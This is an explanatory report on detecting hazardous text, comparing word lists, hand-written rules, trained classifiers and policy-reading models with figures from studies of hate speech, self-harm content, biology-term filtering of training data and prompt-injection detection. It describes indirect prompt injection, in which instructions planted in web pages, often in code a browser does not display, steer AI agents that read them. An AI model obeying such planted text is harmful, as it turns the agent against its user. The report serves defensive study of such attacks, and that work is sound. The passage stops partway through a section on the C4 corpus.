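# Detecting hazardous text: what word lists miss, and whether learned models can find it

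## What hazardous text is and how a detector is judged

Online platforms and AI companies use software to find dangerous text because they receive far more text than people could read. Hazardous text is text that can harm its reader, give dangerous know-how, or misdirect an AI system that reads it. A detector is any program that labels text as hazardous or not. Some detectors only look for words on a list, while others are large language models. Much of the disagreement about detectors is over what should follow if nobody can write down every combination of words that signals danger.

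### Three kinds of hazard

The most familiar kind of hazardous text, such as hate, bullying or encouragement to self-harm, hurts the person who reads it. A mild example is a post that mocks a classmate's stammer and invites others to join in, which could be written entirely in ordinary words. More serious cases are not rare. According to *Protecting people from online suicide and self harm material*, a page from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, about four per cent of UK internet users had seen content promoting suicide in the previous month, and children were more likely to see it than adults.

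Text can also convey dangerous know-how. Instructions for making something dangerous can have the same form as a bread recipe, with measured quantities, a temperature, ordered steps and perhaps a friendly word of encouragement. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that a language model's reply can be polite and free of profanity and still give detailed instructions for illicit activity. Such text may not harm its reader, but it can put other people in danger later.

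The newest kind of hazardous text exists because AI agents now read the web for people. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that opens pages and takes actions for a user. It receives the user's request and the page as text, and it may follow an instruction that somebody planted in the page. This is usually called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the instruction is in a page, email or document that the agent reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, with the AI as the target. In its example, a comment on a listing steers an agent researching a holiday towards the wrong place to stay.

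In April 2026 Google described a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Many of the injections it found were pranks. One, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, was "Tweet like a bird". That line is harmless to a human reader, and most people would never read it. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that about 70% of the injections they validated were in parts of the page's code that a browser does not display.

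### Hazardous text and topical text

Topical text is text about a dangerous subject that is not itself harmful, such as news, medical advice or history. For example, a harmful page might present self-harm as a healthy way of coping with problems, while a topical page from a health service explains how to recognise that a friend is struggling and where to find help. The two pages share much of their vocabulary, and the second may well use the word "self-harm" more often. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sort web pages into safe, topical and toxic, and give a similar example, a medical article on suicide prevention that a moderation tool flags because of its keywords.

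UK law classifies text as harmful by what it does. Under the Online Safety Act, self-harm content is harmful to children if it encourages, promotes or gives instructions for an act of deliberate self-injury. Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025) classes charity resources, National Health Service pages and research on how common self-harm is as not harmful, and Ofcom does not expect services to keep children away from them.

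What Ofcom calls recovery content, in which people describe getting better, lies between the two. Ofcom counts a recovery diary as harmful if it describes methods in enough detail for a child to copy them, even if its author meant only to help. Mendu and colleagues instead separate topical from toxic pages by intent. The two tests can give different answers for the same diary, so whether a detector is right depends on the definition used. Even people who share a definition disagree about some cases. When two specialists independently labelled a test set of 491 web pages for Mendu and colleagues, their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

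Text aimed at AI agents poses the same difficulty. When Google did a naive search for typical injection phrases, most of the matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google also found site owners who had added instructions so that AI summaries of their pages would include relevant context. It counted these as benign, but noted that the same technique would be malicious if the added information were false.

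### Where detectors run, and what kinds there are

Platforms run detectors on their users' posts, partly because laws such as the Online Safety Act require them to protect people from harmful content. AI companies run detectors on the inputs and outputs of language models. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls models that do this guard models and describes their use as widespread. Developers also run detectors on training data before a model learns from it. The newest use is checking web pages that an agent has just opened. The deployed browser agent that supplied most of the data for *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks pages with a classifier built on a language model and with 25 hand-written text patterns.

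These places differ in how fast a detector must be and what harm its mistakes do. A filter on a live chat has to finish before the user notices a delay, whereas a filter on training data can run more slowly. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which reports a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners, suggests that a developer might run a small model live and a much larger one on stored data. A false alarm on a user's post can silence somebody looking for support. In an agent, it interrupts a task the user wanted done, and in training data it removes a page that might have taught the model something useful.

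Detectors fall into three families.

A blocklist is a list of words or phrases that trigger a flag when they appear in a text. A rule is a hand-written condition on the wording of a text, such as a pattern or a count of listed terms. Anyone who can read the list or the rule can see exactly why it flagged a page.

A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to give a text a hazard score. Its makers supply the examples and labels but do not specify which features of the text should count.

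A policy-reading model is a language model that takes a written policy and a text and works out whether the text breaks the policy. Its operators can change what it flags by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

### Counting the errors

Many detectors give a text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. OpenAI's moderation tool, which *Test-Time Safety Alignment* uses to measure harm, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, along with a yes-or-no flag.

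Suppose a detector scores 1,000 pages, of which 100 are hazardous and 900 are harmless. The table shows the results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Hazardous pages flagged (of 100) | Harmless pages flagged (of 900) | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 180 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 9 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1% |

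Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hazardous. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 125 pages, of which 80 are hazardous, for a precision of 80/125, or 0.64. Recall is the share of hazardous texts that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 45 out of 900. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flagged all 1,000 pages would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but the F1 is only 0.18.

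Accuracy, the share of all pages that a detector gets right, is a poor measure when hazards are uncommon. A detector that never flagged anything would get 900 of these 1,000 pages right.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 flags 36 fewer harmless pages but misses 20 more hazardous ones. Lowering it to 0.2 catches 15 more hazardous pages but flags 135 more harmless ones. No threshold eliminates both errors; that would require a detector that separates the two groups better. The table also shows that F1 can hide important differences. It is 0.71 at both 0.5 and 0.8, yet the choice between those settings would matter both to an operator who screens training data and to one who deletes people's posts.

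Published results show the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on pairs of web pages that differed only in that one contained a prompt injection. On pages in HTML, the code in which web pages are written, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an F1 of 91.6 (on a scale of 100) and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the clean pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower F1, 86.5, but wrongly flagged only 4.0%. These scores imply that Astra caught about 97% of the injections and Opus about 80%. Which is the better detector depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, and on the base rate, the share of all texts that are hazardous. Half the pages in this test contained an injection, whereas Khodayari and colleagues analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and validated injections on 11,700 pages.

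Recall also measures only how many of the already recognised hazards a detector finds. Chen and colleagues took most of their attacks from real websites. They asked three language models, twice each, whether a page contained an injection, and included the page only if at least four of the six answers were yes. An injection that all three models reliably overlook is therefore left out of the test, and missing it doesn't lower a detector's recall.

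### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Every figure so far describes a detector's performance on one set of pages. Out-of-distribution text differs in source, form or subject from the text the detector was trained on. For a classifier trained on news articles, examples include a forum thread full of slang and a legal contract.

The usual way to test a classifier is to gather labelled texts, set some aside at random, train on the rest and then score the classifier on the part set aside. Because the test texts come from the same sources as the training texts, a classifier can score well by recognising the source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examines this problem in 18 datasets of prompts for language models, about 105,000 texts in all. Six of the datasets contained only malicious texts and five only harmless ones, among them a set of office emails. A classifier that has learned what those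 emails look like will label them all correctly, even if it has learned nothing about attacks. The sources were also easy to tell apart, since a separate classifier trained to identify which dataset a text came from was right 96.6% of the time.

To fix this, Fomin trained the detectors on all the datasets but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The detectors were probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. He measured them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 on familiar data and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a roughly 22-fold increase.

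The losses also varied widely around the average. On the six datasets that came with an official test portion, leaving out the whole dataset lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 25.4 percentage points, and an operator could not have predicted which loss to expect from the score on familiar data. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger drops, with probes scoring above 98% on familiar data and close to zero on some unfamiliar sets. Both results concern probes and prompts, so they do not settle how a different sort of detector would do on web pages, but they do show that a high score on familiar data is compatible with almost any performance elsewhere.

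Chen and colleagues remove part of the problem by pairing each attacked page with a clean copy of the same page, so a detector cannot score well on their test by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks. Their own small trained detector reached an F1 of 98.3 on HTML pages, well ahead of Astra. But the comparison favours their detector, because it had trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection as the test, while Astra worked only from a prompt.

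Unfamiliar text is common enough that an operator can't ignore it. Ofcom warns that self-harm content changes rapidly, including the vocabulary its users share, and François and colleagues note that classifiers may need retraining as the data they process changes.

People who accept that no list of words can be complete still disagree about how to detect hazardous text. Some would keep blocklists and rules because they are fast and anyone can inspect them. Others favour classifiers trained on examples, and a third group favours models that reason from a written policy. A fourth group thinks no filter on text alone is enough, since the harm can depend on who is reading and on what an AI system can do next. These four groups disagree on two factual questions. The first is whether learned detectors respond to what a text means or mostly to how it is worded, which matters most on text unlike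 their training examples. The second is how many errors each method makes, and how much it costs to run, when checking millions of pages.

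## The case that danger cannot be listed word by word

Two reasons support the claim that no list of dangerous phrases can be complete. There are too many combinations of words for anyone to judge, and the same words can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses them, about what and for what purpose. The number of combinations is a problem only for lists, while the dependence on context is a problem for any detector that looks at wording.

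### Counting the combinations

A language with 20,000 words in common use has 400 million ordered pairs of words (20,000 × 20,000), 8 trillion ordered triples, and about 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> four-word sequences. A person who tried to mark every dangerous combination, judging one a second without stopping, would need about 250,000 years for the triples alone. The four-word sequences would take five billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. Manning and Schütze (1999), in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, use the same counts to explain why a program that predicts the next word cannot keep a separate record for every sequence that might come before it.

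Most of these combinations are nonsense, like "the of seven", and nobody would need to judge them. So the arithmetic matters only if real writing keeps producing new sequences. Researchers who build language models have measured this for decades, because their programs have no count for a sequence missing from their data. In one early case that Manning and Schütze describe, IBM researchers collected 1.5 million words of laser patents and found that 23% of the three-word sequences in further text from the same collection were new, even though patents are repetitive.

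Collecting more text reduces the share of unseen word sequences, but slowly. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* cites a later IBM study in which researchers used almost 366 million words of English and still expected 14.7% of the three-word sequences in any new text to be unseen. Longer sequences are much more likely to be new. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched a collection of 334 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for sequences that appeared in newer Reddit posts and scientific papers. Only 5% of the two-token sequences were new, but 98% of the ten-token sequences were. They used newer text because the collection's test portion contained copies of training documents, which would have made new writing look more familiar than it is.

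Jurafsky and Martin (2026) conclude in *Speech and Language Processing* that even the entire web is too small to give good counts of whole sentences, since people invent new sentences all the time. For example, Manning and Schütze note that any number can follow the words "comes across", and no collection of text will contain every number.

A list of phrases that somebody has already judged would therefore cover very little of the longer wording on a new page, though nearly all of that new wording is not dangerous. The number of combinations isn't a problem for a list of single words, because a person judging one word a second could finish all 20,000 in less than six hours. Many blocklists consist mainly of single words and short phrases, so the case against them needs a different argument.

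### One word in six sentences

The argument is that whether a word signals danger depends on its context. The sentences below are simple examples, and five of them use some form of the word "kill".

| Sentence | Uses "kill"? | Hazardous? |
|---|---|---|
| If the script hangs, kill the Python process and start again. | Yes | No |
| The storm killed two people on Sunday. | Yes | No |
| My sister will kill me if I miss her recital. | Yes | No |
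| He wrote "I will kill you", so we called the police. | Yes | No |
| I will kill you. | Yes | Yes |
| I know which way you walk home, and tomorrow you won't get there. | No | Yes |

A blocklist that contains "kill" and its other forms flags the first five sentences. Only one of them is a threat, so the list's precision is 0.2. It misses the other threat, which is the last sentence, so its recall is 0.5.

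Listing the longer phrase "I will kill you" instead would stop the list from flagging the computing advice, the news report and the joke about the recital. It would still flag the report to the police, which contains the whole threat. Any list that flags the threat must also flag every text that quotes it, and adding entries can't remove a flag. To catch the last sentence, the list would need an entry such as "walk home", which would also flag many messages about ordinary evening plans.

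Even the fifth sentence is a threat only on the most natural reading. A friend might send those four words to somebody who has just given away the ending of a film, and a novelist might give them to a villain. Even a list of every possible sentence, with a careful judge's verdict on each, would have to treat the friend and a stalker the same way, because they wrote the same thing. This is a stronger objection than the arithmetic, since it applies to a list of any size. The surrounding text sometimes settles the matter, as a chapter heading or the previous message would here. When nothing in the text does, no detector that reads only the text can get both cases right.

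Quotation causes the same trouble with prompt injection, and it probably explains why Google's search matched so many articles about the subject.

### False alarms

The best-known false alarms are cruder than the examples above. In April 1996 the profanity filter of AOL, an American internet provider, stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Engineers have called this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem ever since, and it has kept happening. In 2018 Google's shopping search blocked Burgundy wine after a hasty change meant to hide weapons, probably because "Burgundy" contains "gun".

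These cases are weaker evidence against blocklists than they seem, because a program that matches whole words, or that has a list of permitted exceptions, avoids most of them. When a filter in the New Zealand town of Whakatāne blocked searches for the town's name, the town added the name to the exceptions. It is harder to see how a list could handle the word "bone", which an online palaeontology conference's software blocked in 2020. The software had matched the right word, but the word was harmless in that context. In 2024 Facebook's filters treated the initials "CP" as a reference to child abuse material, and a charity for teenagers with cerebral palsy lost its page for a year.

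Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, measured how often such errors happen with Hatebase, a large public list of hate terms compiled by internet users. They took about 25,000 tweets that contained a term from the list and had at least three people label each one. Only 5% of the tweets received a majority of votes for hate speech. Some tweets were in the sample only because they contained "bird" or "charlie", which were both on the list.

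Whether that 5% is the right measure depends on what the list is for. The labellers put another 76% of the tweets in a separate category, offensive but not hateful. A platform that wanted to remove both kinds would have found the list right about four times in five. Every tweet in the sample contained a listed term, so the study could not measure how much hate speech the list would have missed.

Many entries on such lists are ordinary words with a second, hostile meaning. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) combined nine collections of abusive terms and matched them to dictionary entries, which left 6,696 words. At least 2,503 of these had both a derogatory sense and a neutral one. "Snowflake", for instance, is now also a political insult. The exact share is uncertain. When the researchers gave a small language model the definitions of those 2,503 words, but not the words themselves,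 it classified 2,427 as having both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning in one set-up and 522 in another.

### Misses

A blocklist misses any hazardous wording its compilers did not anticipate. People can paraphrase, and a post can mock a classmate's stammer without using a rude word. People also use euphemisms, as in the familiar threat "it would be a shame if something happened to your shop", which contains only mild words. A spelling mistake can be enough to get a word past a list that matches exact letters.

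When slang gives an everyday word a hostile meaning, a word list misses it until the word is added, and then flags everyone who still uses it in the old way. Regular updates therefore reduce misses but increase false alarms. Classifiers trained on old examples go out of date too. Franzese and colleagues cite earlier work in which hate speech models lost more than 10 to 15% of their F1 score on text written long after their training data, so ageing alone is not a reason to prefer a learned detector.

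Hatebase covers 95 languages, according to *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021), out of several thousand that people speak. Translating an English list does not fill the gap, because insults and their double meanings rarely carry over. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of tests in ten languages, leaves out two of the English tests, one on harmless words that look like slurs and one on slurs that a group has reclaimed, because most of the ten languages had no direct equivalent.

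### HateCheck and the Twitch audit

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the English original of those tests, *HateCheck*, to isolate cases where a text's wording does not match its meaning. It contains 3,728 short texts in 29 groups, each of which tests one thing. They first interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several complained that moderation systems flagged users who had quoted abuse to condemn it.

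Eighteen of the groups contain hateful texts, and the other eleven contain harmless texts that differ as little as possible from hateful ones. One harmless text, "I really can't stand cauliflower", has the same form as a statement of hatred towards a group of people. A detector that relies on hostile phrases will tend to label both texts in such a pair the same way, and so get one wrong.

The researchers tested four detectors in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model, that they had trained on different sets of labelled tweets, including the set from Davidson and colleagues. The other two were commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of texts each detector labelled correctly.

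| Type of text | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, other tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless texts | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Hateful statement negated ("nobody deserves to...") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Dislike of objects | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 100.0 |

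Perspective was the best of the four overall, yet it still flagged more than four in five of the texts that quoted hate to condemn it. SiftNinja's high scores on harmless text mean little, because it hardly flagged anything. The detectors did much better when the hostile phrase was aimed at cauliflower, so they were not reacting to every hostile phrase regardless of its target. Three of the four failed on quotation and negation, where a few extra words reverse the meaning of a phrase without removing it, as in the report to the police.

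HateCheck, a test designed to find weaknesses in detectors, dates from an earlier era of language models. According to its paper, a good score shows only that a detector lacks a particular fault. Its short invented sentences also don't show how often people quote or negate hate in real conversations. The next generation of models still had difficulty, however. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports average error rates of 94% for Llama-3, 77% for Mistral and 85% for Flan-T5 on the texts that quote hate to condemn it. All three models are now old, so these figures don't show how the best current ones would do.

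An audit of a working system found similar problems on a larger scale. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the streaming site Twitch's tool for moderating live chat. They chose AutoMod partly because it is a learned system rather than a blocklist, and auditing a blocklist would only have shown how long the list was. Some messages, mostly ones with slurs, disappeared before reaching AutoMod, so Twitch also seems to run something like a blocklist first.

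The researchers set up private channels and sent more than 107,000 comments from four public datasets through them, with AutoMod's filters for discriminatory content at their strictest. AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments. On the two datasets of implicit hate, which conveys contempt through stereotype and insinuation, it caught 6% and 7%. The researchers then took 110 offensive comments that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had let through, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. All 110 were then blocked. The filter in front of AutoMod may have blocked some of them, because the audit's recall figures include messages that never got past that filter.

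AutoMod also flagged harmless text. Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in an empowering context. The researchers had a language model write harmless sentences, some of them educational, using 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Twenty phrases is a small sample, and the researchers had picked them to be difficult, so the rate for ordinary chat is probably much lower. In the main test, AutoMod flagged about 16% of the harmless comments.

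The audit shows that a learned detector can behave much like a list of slurs. It doesn't prove that word lists fail, because the system it tested, AutoMod, had learned from data. Not every learned detector behaves this way. The researchers gave Twitch's guidelines to seven openly available language models and asked them to judge comments, and all seven had a recall and an F1 of roughly 0.7 or higher. Much of the weakness was therefore specific to AutoMod.

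### Rules with variables

The obvious weakness in this arithmetic is that a rule can have slots, so nobody has to write out combinations one at a time. "I [really] [can't stand] [cauliflower]", with ten choices for the first slot, twenty for the second and 500 foods for the third, covers 100,000 sentences with one pattern and 530 entries. If the last slot accepts anything, the rule covers an unlimited number of sentences. Röttger and colleagues used slots to make HateCheck, producing 3,495 of their draft texts from 460 templates by filling in group names and slurs.

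Grouping words has a similar effect. Manning and Schütze suggest grouping words into classes by meaning as one way to reduce the number of sequences. Sorting the 20,000 words into 200 classes would give 8 million triples of classes instead of 8 trillion triples of words. Judging them at one a second would take about three months instead of 250,000 years. So the number of possible phrases makes listing them impractical, but it is little obstacle to writing rules.

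Context is a much more serious problem for rules. A rule might flag "kill" when a person follows it and ignore it when a thing does, which would deal with the Python process. It would still flag the joke about the sister. Its author could add an exception for jokes of that form, and another for words inside quotation marks. But some people quote a threat because they approve of it, so the second exception needs its own exception. These repairs are reasonable, and some will help a great deal, but no rule based on wording can separate two messages with identical wording.

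How much this matters depends on how often harmless and hazardous texts on a subject use the same words. This happens constantly in everyday conversation but may happen less in a technical field, which is why a blocklist of specialist biology terms can be more useful than one of insults.

Someone would also have to write the rules. Programmers tried something similar in the 1970s and 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying hand-written "if this, then that" rules. MYCIN, a well-known example from Stanford University, had several hundred rules for diagnosing serious infections and choosing antibiotics. Its rules had variables, so they applied to patients nobody had described in advance, and in trials its advice compared well with specialists' advice.

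The hard part was getting the rules out of the specialists. Doctors could usually diagnose a patient more easily than they could explain how they knew. When programmers turned the doctors' explanations into rules, a new case would often show that a rule needed a condition nobody had mentioned. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had already argued in the 1960s that people in general know more than they can tell.

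A moderator is in much the same position. She can sort the six sentences above at a glance, but a rule she wrote to explain why one of them is a joke would probably fail on the next joke. Her task is in one way harder than the doctors', because MYCIN covered a narrow field of medicine and threats can be about anything. MYCIN did well, so hand-written rules can be useful, but the precedent suggests that they work best where the subject is narrow and experts can say most of what they know.

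None of this proves that a learned model will do better. A learned model is also finite. It has a fixed number of parameters and was trained on a limited number of examples, and nearly every long sequence it processes will be new to it, as it would be to a list. Being finite can't be enough to rule out a detector, because it would also rule out every other one, including human moderators. People know a limited number of words and ways to combine them, and this lets them understand sentences they have never heard.

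A detector's value depends on how it generalizes to new text. A rule generalizes only through the slots its author chose, so anyone can read it and see what it will cover. A trained classifier generalizes through whatever patterns it found in its examples. Those patterns may include the difference between making a threat and reporting one, which the moderator could not put into words. They may also be little more than the presence of a slur, as seems to have happened with AutoMod, and the people who trained the classifier may not find out which until somebody tests it.

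## The case for keeping word lists and rules

Defenders of blocklists and rules can accept that no list will ever be complete and still argue that one can be the best detector for a particular job, because it takes very little computation and its mistakes are easy to trace. They also argue that some hazards have a technical vocabulary, so individual words are stronger evidence of a hazard there than in everyday conversation.

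### Cheap, predictable and easy to correct

A program can check a page for thousands of listed words in a single pass on an ordinary processor, without the graphics chips that language models usually need. Word lists are therefore fast enough for live chat and cheap enough to run on an archive of the web.

A list is also predictable. If a gardening forum's list contains "shoot" and flags a question about tomato plants, the forum's operator can find the entry that caused the flag, explain it to the person who asked, and delete it. Before deleting it, she can search old messages for "shoot" to see what the deletion would let through. She can't preview the effects of retraining a classifier in the same way, because training it on the tomato question may also change how it classifies messages that have nothing to do with tomatoes. A policy-reading model is as easy to edit as a list, but she would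 have to run it again on the old messages to see what her edit had changed.

Editing a list takes minutes, but someone with the authority to fix the mistake has to notice it first. The cerebral palsy charity lost its Facebook page for a year because of two letters.

### A blocklist of biology terms

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of a technical blocklist. They wanted to train a language model that had never learned the biology most relevant to weapons. They were concerned about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous questions, but other people can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of further training. Teaching the model knowledge it never acquired should be harder.

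They therefore had to find the relevant pages among about 410 million web documents, which made up the main training data, and another 89 million documents used at the end of training. The second set had a higher proportion of scientific papers.

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP, a public benchmark that measures hazardous knowledge in language models, for labelled examples. It comes with a collection of biology papers on subjects close to biological weapons. These papers are safe enough to share with other researchers, so they serve as a stand-in for dangerous text. The team treated them as the hazardous class and a larger set of general biology papers as harmless.

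The researchers built the list from 15,231 of the hazardous papers and kept others for testing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, picked out scientific terms in each paper that rarely occur in ordinary writing. In a second pass, the same model judged whether each term, on its own, related to biological risk. The researchers also required that at least 40% of a term's occurrences in the collection come from the hazardous papers. The final list had 6,178 terms.

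This method avoids much of the bottleneck that slowed the builders of expert systems. A language model extracted the vocabulary of virology from what virologists had published, so no virologist had to write it down. The result was still a plain list, which a person could check in about nine hours at five seconds per term.

The 40% cut-off is loose, since up to 60% of a term's occurrences could still be in harmless papers. But the filter flagged only documents with two or more listed terms, so it combined a word list with a simple rule.

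The researchers tried two ways of handling a flagged document, either deleting it at once or passing it to a classifier. The classifier was a version of the small language model ModernBERT that they had trained on about 198,000 labelled texts. They preferred deleting too much to deleting too little, so they set its threshold very low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The word list passed 91.58% of the main training documents, so the classifier did not have to process them. In the final set, the list flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier confirmed slightly more than half of those, so together they removed 4.96% of the set.

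The most compute-intensive version of the filter added 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model. Generating extra examples for the classifier took about half of that. The figure excludes the word-list searches, which ran on ordinary processors and used so little computation by comparison that the researchers did not count them.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues then trained a series of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed only in how the researchers had filtered the training data. They tested the models' hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. Many of these are poor tests of knowledge, since always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46%. The researchers therefore removed every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, which never showed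 the model the four options together and instead measured which answer it rated most probable. Guessing scores 25% in both formats.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is an average over four standard tests of general knowledge, language and common sense.

| Filter on main data | Filter on final data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General tests |
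|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| List | List | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

Every filtered model scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden. With the options shown, the filtered models lost between six and nine points but stayed well above chance. Every filter changed the general score by less than two points. The list alone kept hazardous knowledge out about as well as the list and classifier together, and it lowered the general score by about half a point.

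The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times what models with earlier safeguards could withstand. They could still answer questions about a hazardous passage when given the text, so the filter controls only what a model has memorised. The models were also small and modestly trained, and even the unfiltered one answered barely half of WMDP's full set of biology questions correctly. The result may not carry over to much larger models.

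### Why 98% is not recall on the open web

In a separate test of the list itself, O'Brien and colleagues measured a recall of 98%. The list's precision was 58% on texts that came mainly from scientific papers, and 44% once they added web documents. The test could not have shown that the list finds 98% of the hazardous pages on the web.

The hazardous papers in the test were different from the papers that had supplied the list's terms, but they came from the same collection and covered the same narrow subjects in the same technical language. The researchers knew this was a weakness and tried to add variety by having a language model rewrite each paper as an article, a lecture and an exam. These rewrites made up three-quarters of the hazardous texts in the paper-based part of the test. However, the researchers instructed the model to keep all the technical terminology in the articles and lectures,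 and the list works by matching that terminology.

The researchers drew the web documents from pages that the list had already flagged, then used Llama to classify which were hazardous. The test therefore excluded any hazardous page without listed terms, so it could not measure how often the list misses hazardous pages.

The published figures bear this out. The paper-based part of the test had 9,782 hazardous texts, of which the list caught 98.02%. The web documents added 1,027 hazardous pages. If the list caught all of those, its recall on the whole test should be

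(0.9802 × 9,782 + 1,027) / 10,809 = 0.9821.

The paper reports 98.21%. The slight rise in recall came from adding pages that the list was certain to catch.

The same web documents are better evidence about false alarms. Llama classified only about 11% of roughly 75,000 flagged web pages as hazardous, even though it was instructed to count borderline cases. The precision of 44% is therefore an average over two very different kinds of text. A version of the filter with the classifier's threshold at 0.5 deleted a similar share of the flagged documents in the main training data, about one in nine, or 0.94% of all documents there. This isn't independent confirmation, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels. If the 11% is roughly right, using the list alone deleted about 30 million harmless documents from the main training data.

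The list's recall on those documents is unknown. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure it, because labelling large amounts of data is difficult. Recall depends heavily on how many hazardous documents the list passed. The list flagged 8.42% of the documents, and about 11% of those were hazardous, so the hazardous documents it caught were a little under 1% of the total. If one in 1,000 of the passed documents was hazardous, recall was about 91%. If one in 100 was, recall was only about 50%. An expert who read 1,000 passed documents would expect to find one hazardous document in the first case and ten in the second, so even a small sample would have helped distinguish them.

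The researchers instead infer that recall was high, because the trained models would have learned more if the filter had missed much. This is fairly good evidence about the facts that WMDP tests, because the models trained on real web pages. But WMDP's question writers drew on papers in the same collection that supplied the terms, so a model could fail this test and still have learned other hazardous biology from pages with a different vocabulary.

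### A keyword list for image prompts

A word list looks even better when its makers take the words from the test itself. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents 6,432 prompts that lead image generators to produce unwanted pictures, from violent scenes to copies of company logos. The researchers measured how often the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced such pictures with different filters in place.

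Without a filter, an average of 79% of prompts across 14 categories produced unsafe images. A keyword list reduced this to 12%, the best result for any single filter. A trained text classifier came second. The paper gives the classifier's average as 17%, but the paper's 14 category figures average 25%. Two filters that inspect the finished image reduced the share to only 51% and 66%. All four filters together reduced it to 9%.

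Zhang and colleagues built the list because existing ones covered too few of the risks in their data set. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract keywords from the same prompts they then used for the test. For 11 categories they kept the 20 most frequent keywords. For political figures, logos and cartoon characters they listed every name that occurred in the prompts, so the list recognised every logo and cartoon prompt. The text classifier did worst in those two categories, which its developers had not designed it to detect. It beat the list in three others, including weapons.

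The prompts also suited a word list. To make them clearer, the researchers had language models rewrite them, with an instruction to emphasise each one's category. That probably made telltale words more common than in prompts from ordinary users. Every prompt in the test was also risky, so a list that blocked nearly all text might have scored even better, and the test could not measure how often the list would block a harmless prompt.

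So this result, like the biology list's recall, mostly measures how well a list recovers the vocabulary it came from. It does support the defenders on the narrower point that a few words are hard to avoid in some subjects. In categories such as drug crime, a single keyword picked out about 90% of the prompts.

### The pages that C4's blocklist removed

An older study, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), looked at what a word list removes by mistake. It audited C4, a collection of English web pages from 2019 that developers had used to train several language models. C4's makers had dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

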